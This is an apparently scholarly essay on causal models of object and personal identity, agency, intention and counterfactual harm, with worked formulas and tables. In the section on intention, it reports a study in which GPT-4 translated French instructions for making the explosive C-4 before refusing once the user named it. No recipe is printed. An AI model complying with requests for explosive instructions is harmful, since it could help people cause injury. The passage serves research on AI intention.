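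In the causal continuer theory of Rips, Blok and Newman, a later object therefore has to pass two comparisons. Rips explains them in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*, an essay about finding his way around a Belgian city. The later object must have grown causally out of the earlier one, and closely enough. A heap of shredded paper grows out of a magazine, but it is probably too distant to count as the magazine. If several objects are close enough, the closest of them is the original. In symbols,

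$$C(x) = \{\,y : c(x,y) \ge \theta\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{original}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in C(x)} c(x,y)$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the causal closeness of the later object $y$ to the earlier object $x$, $\theta$ is the lowest closeness that qualifies, and $C(x)$ is the set of candidates. Here are some invented scores with a threshold of 0.4:

| What happens | One candidate | Another candidate | The original |
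|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shreds a magazine | Shreds, 0.1 | None | Nothing |
| A small piece breaks off an iceberg | Large piece, 0.9 | Small piece, 0.1 | Large piece |
| An iceberg breaks in half | East half, 0.5 | West half, 0.5 | A tie |
| A ship gets new planks one by one, and a collector builds a ship from the old ones | New planks, 0.7 | Old planks, 0.6 | New planks |

The last row is the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle that Thomas Hobbes made famous. If the ship with new planks sank, the collector's ship would become the original, even though it had not changed. Whether a thing is the original can therefore depend on what else exists, so a function for "same ship" needs every rival ship as an input, not just the two being compared.

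In one experiment, Rips, Blok and Newman described a machine that copies every particle of a lion called Fred, destroys the old particles and assembles the copies somewhere else. *Divisions of the Physical World* (Rips and Hespos, 2015) reports that participants judged the result to be Fred on over 90% of trials. The figure fell below 50% when some of the particles were copied from another lion or a tiger. People apparently don't require the same matter for identity if the right causal process connects the two animals.

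Having the same features isn't enough to make something the same object, however. *Cognitive Metaphysics* describes a study in which children aged three to six watched a supposed duplicating machine copy their favourite toy. Most chose the toy they thought was the original, and some were too afraid to let their toy go into the machine. The causal continuer theory fits both this result and the one about Fred, because the copy had a closer rival in the original toy and Fred had none. But the studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

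Rips, Blok and Newman also fitted a quantitative version of the theory to judgements about an iceberg that splits into pieces of various sizes. They then showed people Y-shaped maps of streets or rivers and asked which branch continued the trunk. The answers depended on how good a continuation the better branch was and how much better it was than the other, as the theory predicts. Rips points out that the trunk of a street doesn't cause its branches. The map results therefore support the two comparisons but not the claim that closeness has to be causal.

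Closeness also depends on the kind of object. Rips and Hespos review simpler versions of the ship puzzle in which adults and seven-year-olds judged which of two objects was the original. When the object was described as a starfish-like creature, they chose the one with new parts. When it was described as a star-shaped paperweight, they chose the one with the old parts. A modeller would need separate closeness functions for animals and artefacts, and even then might not get agreement. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) cites studies of the original ship puzzle in which adults divided about equally between the two ships.

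An even split causes more trouble, because identity is transitive: if x is y and y is z, then x is z. If both halves of an iceberg are the original, each half must be the other half. Yet in the baseline conditions of *Split identity* (Rips, 2011), 32% to 54% of participants said that both were the original. Rips's further experiments suggest that people may have taken the question to be which half was entitled, in its own right, to be the original. De Freitas and Rips likewise argue that such answers don't show that people's concept of identity is intransitive. When they asked people to imagine being duplicated, the answers shifted towards the copy if the original died.

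The two comparisons can model both readings. "Has a good enough claim to be the original" requires only meeting the threshold, so both halves can qualify, while "is the original" also requires a single winner. A researcher who asks people about split objects should give the model an output for each reading and word her questions accordingly.

Gradual change also causes a problem with transitivity. Suppose each repair to a ship lowers its closeness to the first version by 0.2. After four repairs, the ship scores 0.2 against the first version, which is below the threshold of 0.4. But each version scores 0.8 against the one just before it, so step-by-step comparison counts it as the same ship throughout. The modeller has to choose whether to compare each version with the first or with the one before it. The second option preserves transitivity, but it would let a ship turn into almost anything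 if the steps were small enough.

### Whether identity can be an effect

Carroll and Wentz (2003), in *A Puzzle About Persistence*, find a tension behind accounts like this. It seems that an object lasts only if its earlier states are causally connected to its later ones in a suitable way. But being the same coin at one o'clock as at noon also seems to be simply identity, the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. Nothing causes a coin to be itself, so if lasting through time is just identity, it is hard to see where the causal requirement comes from.

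The puzzle affects how to draw the model, because an arrow from a coin's history to a variable called "same coin" would make identity an effect of that history.

One reply is that the relation between the earlier and the later coin is not identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) explains David Lewis's view that objects extend through time as well as space and have short-lived temporal parts. On this view, the coin at noon and the coin at one o'clock are two parts of one longer-lasting object, and the relation that joins them can be causal. Lewis could still call identity itself "utterly simple and unproblematic". The encyclopedia also presents an objection inspired by Frank Jackson. If no momentary part is identical to an earlier one, the contents of the universe are new at every moment by definition, yet whether matter lasts seems to be a question for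 physics.

A philosopher can also place the causal requirement in the concept of a coin or a ship rather than in identity itself. Many who tie identity to kinds hold that each kind has its own criterion for when an earlier member is the same as a later one. The criterion for ships could depend on repairs and continuous use, while the one for heaps of planks could depend only on the planks. The modeller would still have to find out which criterion people use.

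On a third view, causal history is only evidence that something has lasted. Justin Mooney, for example, gives criteria for telling whether the underlying thing is the same, but denies that any criterion explains what makes it the same.

Where history goes depends on which of these replies we choose. If a coin's history makes it the same coin, history belongs in the map from defining features to the concept, like the patient's "yes" in the model of consent. If history is only evidence, it belongs in a model of how somebody judges whether the coin is the same. As with consent, a model of a network's reasoning can have an arrow from history to "same coin" whichever reply we choose.

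### Two coins behind a screen

Suppose two indistinguishable coins lie side by side on a table. Someone lowers a screen, may or may not swap the coins, and raises the screen. An onlooker may or may not have seen behind it. Is the coin now on the left the one that was there before?

To avoid deciding the answer in advance, the researcher names her variables after places instead of coins. "Swapped" and "watched" are each yes or no. Two position variables record whether there is a coin on the left and on the right afterwards. The history variable, "origin", records where the coin now on the left used to be:

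$$\mathrm{origin} = \begin{cases} \text{left} & \text{if swapped = no} \\ \text{right} & \text{if swapped = yes} \end{cases}$$

"Same coin" is yes exactly when the origin is left. The onlooker gives that answer if she watched, and otherwise can't tell.

| Swapped | Watched | On the table afterwards | Origin of left coin | Same coin | Onlooker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | One coin on each side | Left | Yes | Yes |
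| No | No | One coin on each side | Left | Yes | Can't tell |
| Yes | Yes | One coin on each side | Right | No | No |
| Yes | No | One coin on each side | Right | No | Can't tell |

The coins are in the same positions in every row, but "same coin" is yes in two rows and no in the other two, so no function of the final positions can give the right answer. Examining the coins more closely wouldn't help either, just as examining a diamond wouldn't show whether a thief had replaced it with a perfect copy. Changing "swapped" affects whether it is the same coin, but changing "watched" affects only the onlooker's answer.

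If someone swaps the two coins several times, the history variable only needs to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Two swaps and ten swaps both give the value "left" and have the same effect on the answer, so the variable is not ambiguous in the way total cholesterol is.

That shortcut fails with a third coin. Three coins have six possible arrangements, three reached by an even number of swaps and three by an odd number. The original left coin is on the left in only one arrangement of each group. The researcher therefore couldn't use whether the number was even to infer whether the left coin is the original, and she would need a history variable with three values.

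For an interchange intervention, the base input could be a story in which nobody swaps the coins, and the source input a story in which somebody does. Both stories must state what happened behind the screen. The experimenter copies the activity that she thinks holds the origin from the second story into the first, then asks whether the left coin started on the left. According to the model, the answer should change from yes to no, while the answer to "where are the coins?" should stay the same. If the copied activity held only the final positions, neither answer would change.

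### Slots, unknown objects and generalized equations

The coin model uses slots, which are variables for places that an object may or may not occupy. Each slot has a record of where its contents came from. Slots can also represent objects that don't last. When an iceberg breaks in two, the model fills an empty slot and records the same origin for both pieces. When two raindrops merge, it records two origins for one slot. The model can then apply the causal continuer theory to these records without declaring in advance that either piece is the original.

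This arrangement has some psychological support. *The very same thing* extends a theory of object tokens, the mental records people keep of individual things, to include causal constraints. It discusses someone who meets a vaguely familiar woman on campus and recognizes her only when he recalls a meeting the week before. He could not identify her from her current features until he connected them with that past event.

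The number of slots is still fixed, however, so a model with ten slots can't describe eleven icebergs. In a survey of probabilistic modelling languages, Milch and Russell stress the need to represent uncertainty about which objects exist as well as about their properties. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced a language for doing this in *BLOG*. A model in their language assigns probabilities to possible worlds, which can contain different numbers of objects, with no upper limit. Such models are called open-universe models.

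Ferris's slides on *BLOG* include a motivating example in which an urn holds an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts it back. The task is to infer, after several draws, how many balls the urn holds and whether the same ball came out twice.

The probability that two draws both look blue is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34 if they were the same ball, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they were different balls. With two balls in the urn, the chance of drawing the same one twice starts at 50%, and the two blue observations raise it to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.25), or about 58%. With ten balls, it rises from 10% to about 13%. An open-universe model can average over the possible numbers of balls, giving more weight to those that fit the observations better.

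In this kind of model, each draw has a variable whose value is a ball, and two draws are of the same ball if their values are equal. "Same ball" therefore needn't be an effect of anything. That avoids the puzzle from Carroll and Wentz, but only because the modeller assumes that each ball lasts from one draw to the next. The model describes uncertainty about which ball someone drew, but not what makes a ball the same ball after it loses a chip of paint or breaks in half.

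Open-universe models also have practical drawbacks. Arora, Braz and colleagues (2012) note in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* that general-purpose methods for calculating with these models are far less efficient than methods for more restricted models. In a causal abstraction test, a ball in the source input may also have no counterpart in the base input, a problem shared by programs written separately for each story.

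*Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) relaxes a different part of the definition. With infinitely many variables, ordinary equations can fail to determine a unique solution. If X1 copies X2, X2 copies X3, and so on, the variables can all be 0 or all be 1. An object's path in continuous time has the same problem, because its position at any moment depends on its earlier positions, and there is always another moment in between. The paper's generalized structural-equations models don't require each variable to have its own function. Instead, the modeller directly specifies what can result from each permitted intervention.

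One of their examples resembles the two coins. One of two shells hides a dollar. Suzy turns over one shell, the house turns over the other, and she wins if hers had the dollar. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, so their final state can't determine her winnings. In a generalized model, we can directly specify that turning over the first shell wins a dollar and turning over the second wins nothing. For the coins, we would specify that swapping them makes the answer no and leaving them alone makes it yes.

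Peters and Halpern acknowledge that an ordinary model can also handle the game if it has an extra variable for Suzy's choice. They consider that variable redundant, since the intervention already describes what she did. In a causal abstraction test, though, the experimenter wants to find that variable in the network. A generalized model with no history variable would give the right answers but wouldn't predict any intermediate state to look for. It also can't generally be drawn as a diagram of arrows, so many standard methods of causal analysis don't apply to it.

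Slots with histories therefore seem the best starting point for a test on short stories. Every story has the same variables, and each history is a value that the experimenter can copy from one story to another. If the stories contain more objects than the model has slots, she can add slots or shorten the stories. An open-universe model is worth the extra effort when the number of objects is uncertain, such as when someone has to decide whether two reports describe the same stolen bicycle.

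### Binding and tracking in language models

Researchers have looked inside language models for two simpler abilities. Entity binding is connecting a thing with the facts a text gives about it, and entity tracking is updating those facts as the text goes on.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied binding in nine language models on ten tasks. For instance, a model reads that Ann loves pie and then has to answer who loves pie. Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models find the answer by its position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this method becomes unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists. The models also find the answer through the word bound to it, so that "pie" leads to "Ann", and through a direct pointer to the answer. A causal model that combined the three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language models' predicted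 probabilities for the next word.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used causal abstraction on stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other knowing. They found that a language model labels characters, objects and states by their order in the story and later uses these labels to look up what a character believes. This resembles the variables "watched" and "onlooker's answer" in the coin example.

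In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. Each model learned one of two methods. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements until only one remains. The second works out whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses the first method to choose among the rest.

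These results make it plausible that an experimenter could find a history variable like "origin" in a network. But the tasks test much less than identity, because the text or the set-up already determines which thing is which. There is only one Ann, and her name identifies her each time. In the rearrangement task, each object has its own label, and the input gives every move. A network can succeed by keeping records under the supplied labels, without computing whether an object with a replaced part is still the same object.

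Readers often don't have such labels. Sagi and Rips (2014), in *Identity, Causality, and Pronoun Ambiguity*, discuss the sentences "Albert invited Ron to dinner. He spent hours cleaning the house." They propose that people decide who "he" is by reasoning about causes, in this case that hosts clean before guests arrive. A language model might identify him correctly from familiarity with dinner parties, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it reasons about identity in general.

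A better test would use pairs of stories that end with the same description but have different histories. In one pair, a potter puts two plain grey mugs in a cupboard and either swaps them or leaves them alone. In another, a ship gets new planks, and a collector either burns the old ones or builds a second ship from them. The researcher would ask people for their answers first, since the ship question has no agreed answer, and then check whether changing the network's record of the history changes its answer in the same way as people's.

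## Writing a model of persons and agents

Copies and replaced parts raise the same puzzles for persons as for ships. Persons also act for reasons, and the surgeon and the robber differ partly in what each was trying to do. Researchers have formalized acting for reasons in more detail than anything else about persons, so it is easier to start there.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that has set exactly the right price to maximize its profit would probably change the price if customers became more sensitive to it and the firm found out. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

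Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The best choice depends on both numbers:

| Chance of going where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
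|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | Right |

An ordinary causal model of this scene has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The same diagram would fit a clockwork mouse that always goes right. Kenton and colleagues therefore use a mechanised causal graph, which adds a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable to set how it depends on its causes. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual place of the cheese. An experimenter changes a mechanism over many rounds, so that the mouse can learn about the change. The graph for a real mouse has arrows from the ice and cheese mechanisms to the decision rule, which the graph for a clockwork mouse lacks.

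The mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects whether it gets the cheese. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter stops W from affecting any other variable.
- V's mechanism no longer responds if the experimenter stops V from affecting any other variable.

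The arrow from the cheese to the decision rule is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the first condition holds. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to adapt when the cheese moved, so the second condition also holds. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition, because a mouse whose position made no difference to getting the cheese would ignore the ice.

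The full procedure has four steps:

1. Take each pair of variables, including mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed. Draw an arrow if changing one variable changes the other.
2. Test each arrow between mechanisms to see whether it is terminal.
3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent wants for its own sake) if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism.
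4. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect to the same agent.

For the mouse, the result is one agent with one decision, left or right, and one goal, the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice available. The procedure can fail if the assumptions don't hold. For example, it counts a human and a robot that share a goal as a single agent.

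The definition also has some surprising consequences. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater began to cool the room. But the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

For a causal abstraction test, this supplies most of a high-level model. Suppose a network reads stories about the mouse and predicts its choice. If $p$ is the chance of going where it chose and $q$ is the chance that the cheese is on the right, the model predicts "right" exactly when

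$$(p - 0.5)(q - 0.5) > 0$$

The base story could have the values in the first row of the table, and the source story the values in the last row. The answer to both stories is "right", but if the experimenter copies only the place of the cheese from the source story into the base story, the model predicts "left". If the network also answers "left" after the same change, that would be evidence that it represents the mouse as adapting to its situation. It would not settle whether the network is itself an agent.

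### Criticisms of the definition

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the original definition, give the most detailed criticism of it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They object that the definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. A researcher can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. They also consider the procedure too theoretical to apply in practice, and would prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer.

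Their alternative measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its score is

$$\ln 2 + 0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. One weakness of the measure is that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a small difference at the start takes them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as in the earlier definition, might fix this.

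Both approaches depend on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving a goal out of the model can make one of the goal's causes look like the goal itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more broadly that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, such as where to draw its boundary and which goals count as meaningful. The choice of goals matters because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has, in some sense, the goal of doing so. They present their case as a philosophical argument, not a proof.

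*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to modelling agents from outside because predicting behaviour doesn't explain how mental states cause it. This is a serious objection to a theory of agency, but it matters less when testing whether a network uses the ordinary concept of an agent, since people also apply that concept from outside.

### What an agent intends

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knew that it would, but he didn't do it for that reason. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, capture the difference by asking what would have made another action just as good. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative at least as good for the agent as what it did. In simplified form, the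 condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{actual action}] \le \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{alternative, with } Y \text{ guaranteed}]$$

where $U$ is how good the result is for the agent and $Y$ is a set of outcomes of the actual action. The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller set would do.

Suppose the garage is worth 20 to Bob and the insurance pays 50, so burning the garage gains him 30. If the insurers were going to pay anyway, he would gain more by leaving the garage alone (50), so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing and he would still prefer to burn it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

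The definition uses sets because people often have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, for a net gain of 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit even without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but with any two guaranteed it would be worth 8. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that because it belongs to no minimal set.

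Intention depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't intend this death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle are different people. A model of intention therefore needs one variable for who a person is and another for who the agent believes that person is.

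Ward and colleagues also correct an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which can imply that an agent intends something it cannot influence. For example, a system that recommends videos might do best if the viewer falls asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the system intends this outcome even if it has no way to make anyone fall asleep, which the new definition rules out.

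An AI system's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. It told a user who feared he was having a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it advised him to chew an aspirin. Because the advice changed, GPT-4 had, by this test, intended him to get medical help.

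Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the explosive until the user named it, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the user's knowledge.

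The definition covers only direct intention. In law, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money may also count as indirectly intending the passengers' deaths, so a model of blame might need a separate variable for each kind of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists the work of Ward and colleagues among recent contributions, but still describes agreeing on a formal definition of intention as an open problem.

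### What these definitions leave out of "person"

A mouse and a firm are both agents by these definitions, but few people would call either a person. A patient under anaesthetic is a person but can't adapt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI systems and notes that the definition describes how a system functions, not whether it has experiences. Many people would consider experience essential to being a person.

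The definitions also don't cover persistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* asks what makes you one particular child in an old class photograph rather than another. Having the same goals can't be the answer, since most adults have given up the goals they had at school.

### Three models of the same person

Suppose a woman enters a clinic, and somebody called y is there the next day. Whether y is the same person could depend on any of three features:

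- $m(y)$ is the share of the woman's memories that y has because the woman had the experiences.
- $b(y)$ is 1 if y has the woman's living body, and 0 otherwise.
- $s(y)$ is 1 if the law and the community assign the woman's name, property and obligations to y, and 0 otherwise.

These give three small rival models:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Psychological: same}(y) = 1 &\iff m(y) \ge 0.5 \text{ and nobody else scores as high} \\
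\text{Bodily: same}(y) = 1 &\iff b(y) = 1 \\
\text{Social: same}(y) = 1 &\iff s(y) = 1
\end{aligned}$$

The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. The psychological model needs its last clause because two later people can't both be the woman, just as two halves of an iceberg can't both be the original.

The models differ on the cases that philosophers find difficult:

| What happens | Psychological model | Bodily model | Social model |
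|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic copies her mind into a new body, and she wakes up unharmed | Neither is her | The one with the old body is her | Depends on whom the law and community accept |
| The clinic copies her mind, and her old body dies | The copy is her | Nobody is her | The copy is her if the law and community accept it |
| She loses all her memories | The patient isn't her | The patient is her | The patient is her if she keeps her name, property and obligations |

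Each model has an awkward consequence. On the psychological model, making a copy in the next room ends the woman's existence, though nothing has happened to her. A modeller could require the memories to stay in the same brain, but then the copy wouldn't be her even if the old body died. The modeller could also count character as well as memory, which might reverse the result for memory loss. On the bodily model, if surgeons moved a woman's brain to another body, she would stay with the old body. On the social model, an impostor who fools everybody becomes the person he pretends to be.

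### How far people and philosophers agree

Experiments give some support to the psychological model. Blok, Newman and Rips (2005) told people about an accountant called Jim. After Jim has an accident, surgeons transplant his brain into a new body. People were more willing to say that the recipient was still Jim if his memories had survived the operation.

However, "still Jim" can mean the same individual or someone very like him. In 2016 Berniūnas and Dranseika argued that experiments of this kind don't separate the two meanings well enough. A person who says the patient without memories "isn't Jim any more" may mean only that he has changed a great deal.

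The way a story is told may also affect the answer. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* discusses two cases that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1970. In one, a person's psychology continues without the body, and in the other, the body continues without the psychology. Williams expected readers to favour psychological continuity after the first story and bodily continuity after the second. If he was right, a researcher who used only one kind of story could mistake an effect of the wording for people's concept of a person.

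Philosophers disagree as well. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What is personal identity? | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15%, other 32% |
| Does a person survive a teletransporter that uses new matter? | Survival 35%, death 40%, other 26% |
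| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces the brain? | Survival 27%, death 54%, other 19% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several answers. The biological view is close to the bodily model. *Personal Identity*, an overview, describes the further-fact view as the view that identity involves something beyond the facts about brains, bodies and mental and physical events, though not necessarily a soul. The survey didn't offer a social view.

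The psychological view is the most popular, but fewer than half of the respondents chose it. A smaller share think a person would survive as a digital emulation, so some who favour the psychological view may not accept every copy of a mind as the same person. The comparison is rough, because 1,615 philosophers answered the first question and 1,016 answered the last.

The arguments haven't settled the matter either. Supporters of the psychological view often appeal to the intuition that we would go with our cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, if surgeons moved it to another body. Muñoz-Corcuera (2023), in *The Transplant Intuition as an Argument for the Biological Approach*, uses what we know about brain death to argue that we should either reject this intuition or accept that the psychological view can't explain what matters to us in survival.

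### Testing a network when several models are defensible

One option is to test the network against every model. Let the base story be about a patient who falls asleep before an operation and wakes up as usual, so that all three features are present. In the source story, a different patient wakes up, so all three are absent. The experimenter then copies features from the source into the base and asks whether it is the same person:

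| Copied from the source | Psychological model | Bodily model | Social model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Body | Yes | No | Yes |
| Social standing | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three | No | No | No |

The first three rows distinguish the models, as a well-chosen source input distinguished a + b from a + c in the adding network. The experimenter should check each row as well as the overall score, because a network that output "yes" whenever at least two features were present would match each model in three of the four rows without following any of them.

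Another option is to test only where the models agree. This avoids choosing between them, and it works for the great majority of real patients, who keep their memories, bodies and legal identities together. But it leaves little to test, because the models agree on only two of the eight combinations of the three yes-or-no features, those with all three present or all three absent. Changing one feature in either case always produces a disagreement, so the only exchange left is the last row of the table. As with the one-variable model of harm, passing it wouldn't show how the network reaches its verdict. An AI system that had to deal with copied minds would need an answer in the cases this test leaves out.

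Sometimes a modeller can avoid choosing by replacing "same person" with more specific questions. A bank may need to know only who owes the money, and a doctor only whose body has the allergy. The memory variable may be enough for someone described in an encyclopaedia quoted by Improbable Research (2011), who wants there to be a future person psychologically continuous with him, "whether or not he is me".

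In other cases somebody has to choose. Suppose a woman signs a statement refusing a certain treatment and later loses all her memories. The refusal is the patient's own if she is still the same person, and a stranger's if she is not. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness for prediction as one possible way to choose between frames for agency, but leave the question open. Prediction wouldn't settle this case, because people could agree on everything that will happen to the patient and still disagree about whether the refusal binds the hospital.

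The modeller should therefore state her choice as a value judgement. She could write that she uses the bodily model because she thinks people should be able to make decisions for a time when they have lost their memories, and add that the psychological model would give the opposite result. A reader who disagrees can then replace that one function and run the test again.

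## Writing a model of harm

Suppose the hospital gives the patient the treatment she once refused, and her health improves. After deciding who counts as the same person, the modeller still has to decide whether the hospital harmed the patient. Most formal models of harm compare a person's outcome with some baseline. They differ in which baseline they use and in how the act must be connected to the outcome.

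### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

In 2022, Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a common philosophical view into a formula. The counterfactual comparative account holds that an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Their version compares the act with a default action, which could be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines. For an action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

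$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

where $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced, and the utility $U$ measures how good a result is for the person. Because of the maximum, only shortfalls count. If she would have been worse off under the default, that possibility adds nothing. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

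With a structural causal model, the calculation has three steps:

1. Use what happened to work out how likely each value of the noise terms is for this person.
2. Keep those noise values, set the action to the default and recompute the utility, much as Toker and colleagues did to produce their changed texts.
3. Average the shortfall over the noise values that remain possible.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both therefore have a survival rate of 80%. If a patient's reaction to treatment 2 is independent of whether she would have recovered untreated, it kills 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived:

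| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. For a patient who has already died after treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, because half of such patients would have lived.

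For both treatments, expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3, which equals the rise in the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Someone who maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They propose subtracting the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the utility. With a weight of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

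Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalizes variation treats ordinary market movements as if it had caused them, so it never chooses the trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalizes harm instead, with leaving the investment alone as the default, never lowers her expected return.

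### Why outcome statistics are not enough

A system trained to count deaths after treatment 2 as worse than other deaths, instead of making this calculation, could still do needless harm. Its objective is factual, meaning that the score depends only on the context, the action and what actually happened. Richens and colleagues prove that for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes come about would make maximizing it needlessly harmful, in that another action would have at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining after the change doesn't help. The proof assumes a default and at least two other actions whose possible results overlap, so that none is certain to turn out better than another.

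For example, suppose the two treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now kills some patients and treatment 2 doesn't, but both still have a survival rate of 80%. The outcome statistics are the same as before, so the system still prefers treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

The theorem shows that such a change exists, but it does not show that a system is likely to encounter one. A system that penalizes harm would choose correctly after the swap only if someone gave it the new causal model, because the survival data are the same before and after.

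The paper also applies the definition to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a published model of how symptoms respond to the daily dose and taking no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest expected improvement is 19.3 mg a day, and a weight of 100 on harm lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a small reduction in dose removes much of the harm. One lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and expected improvement by only 2%.

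These figures are calculated from a model, not observed in patients. The model combines a drug effect that varies between patients with a noise term that is the same for a given patient at every dose. The estimate of harm depends on the noise term staying the same across doses, which can't be checked in trials that give each patient only one dose.

### Harm as causing a result below a default utility

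Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024; shorter version 2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. Instead of asking what would have happened without the act, they use a definition of actual causation, which covers what caused a particular event that has already occurred. Under this definition, taking action A rather than B caused outcome X rather than Y if switching to B would have produced Y while some variables stayed at their actual values. The modeller may hold any set of variables fixed, or none.

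An action harms someone if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms her if it meets all three:

- **H1.** The utility of the outcome is below the default utility.
- **H2.** The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** With nothing held fixed, the same alternative would not have led to a worse outcome.

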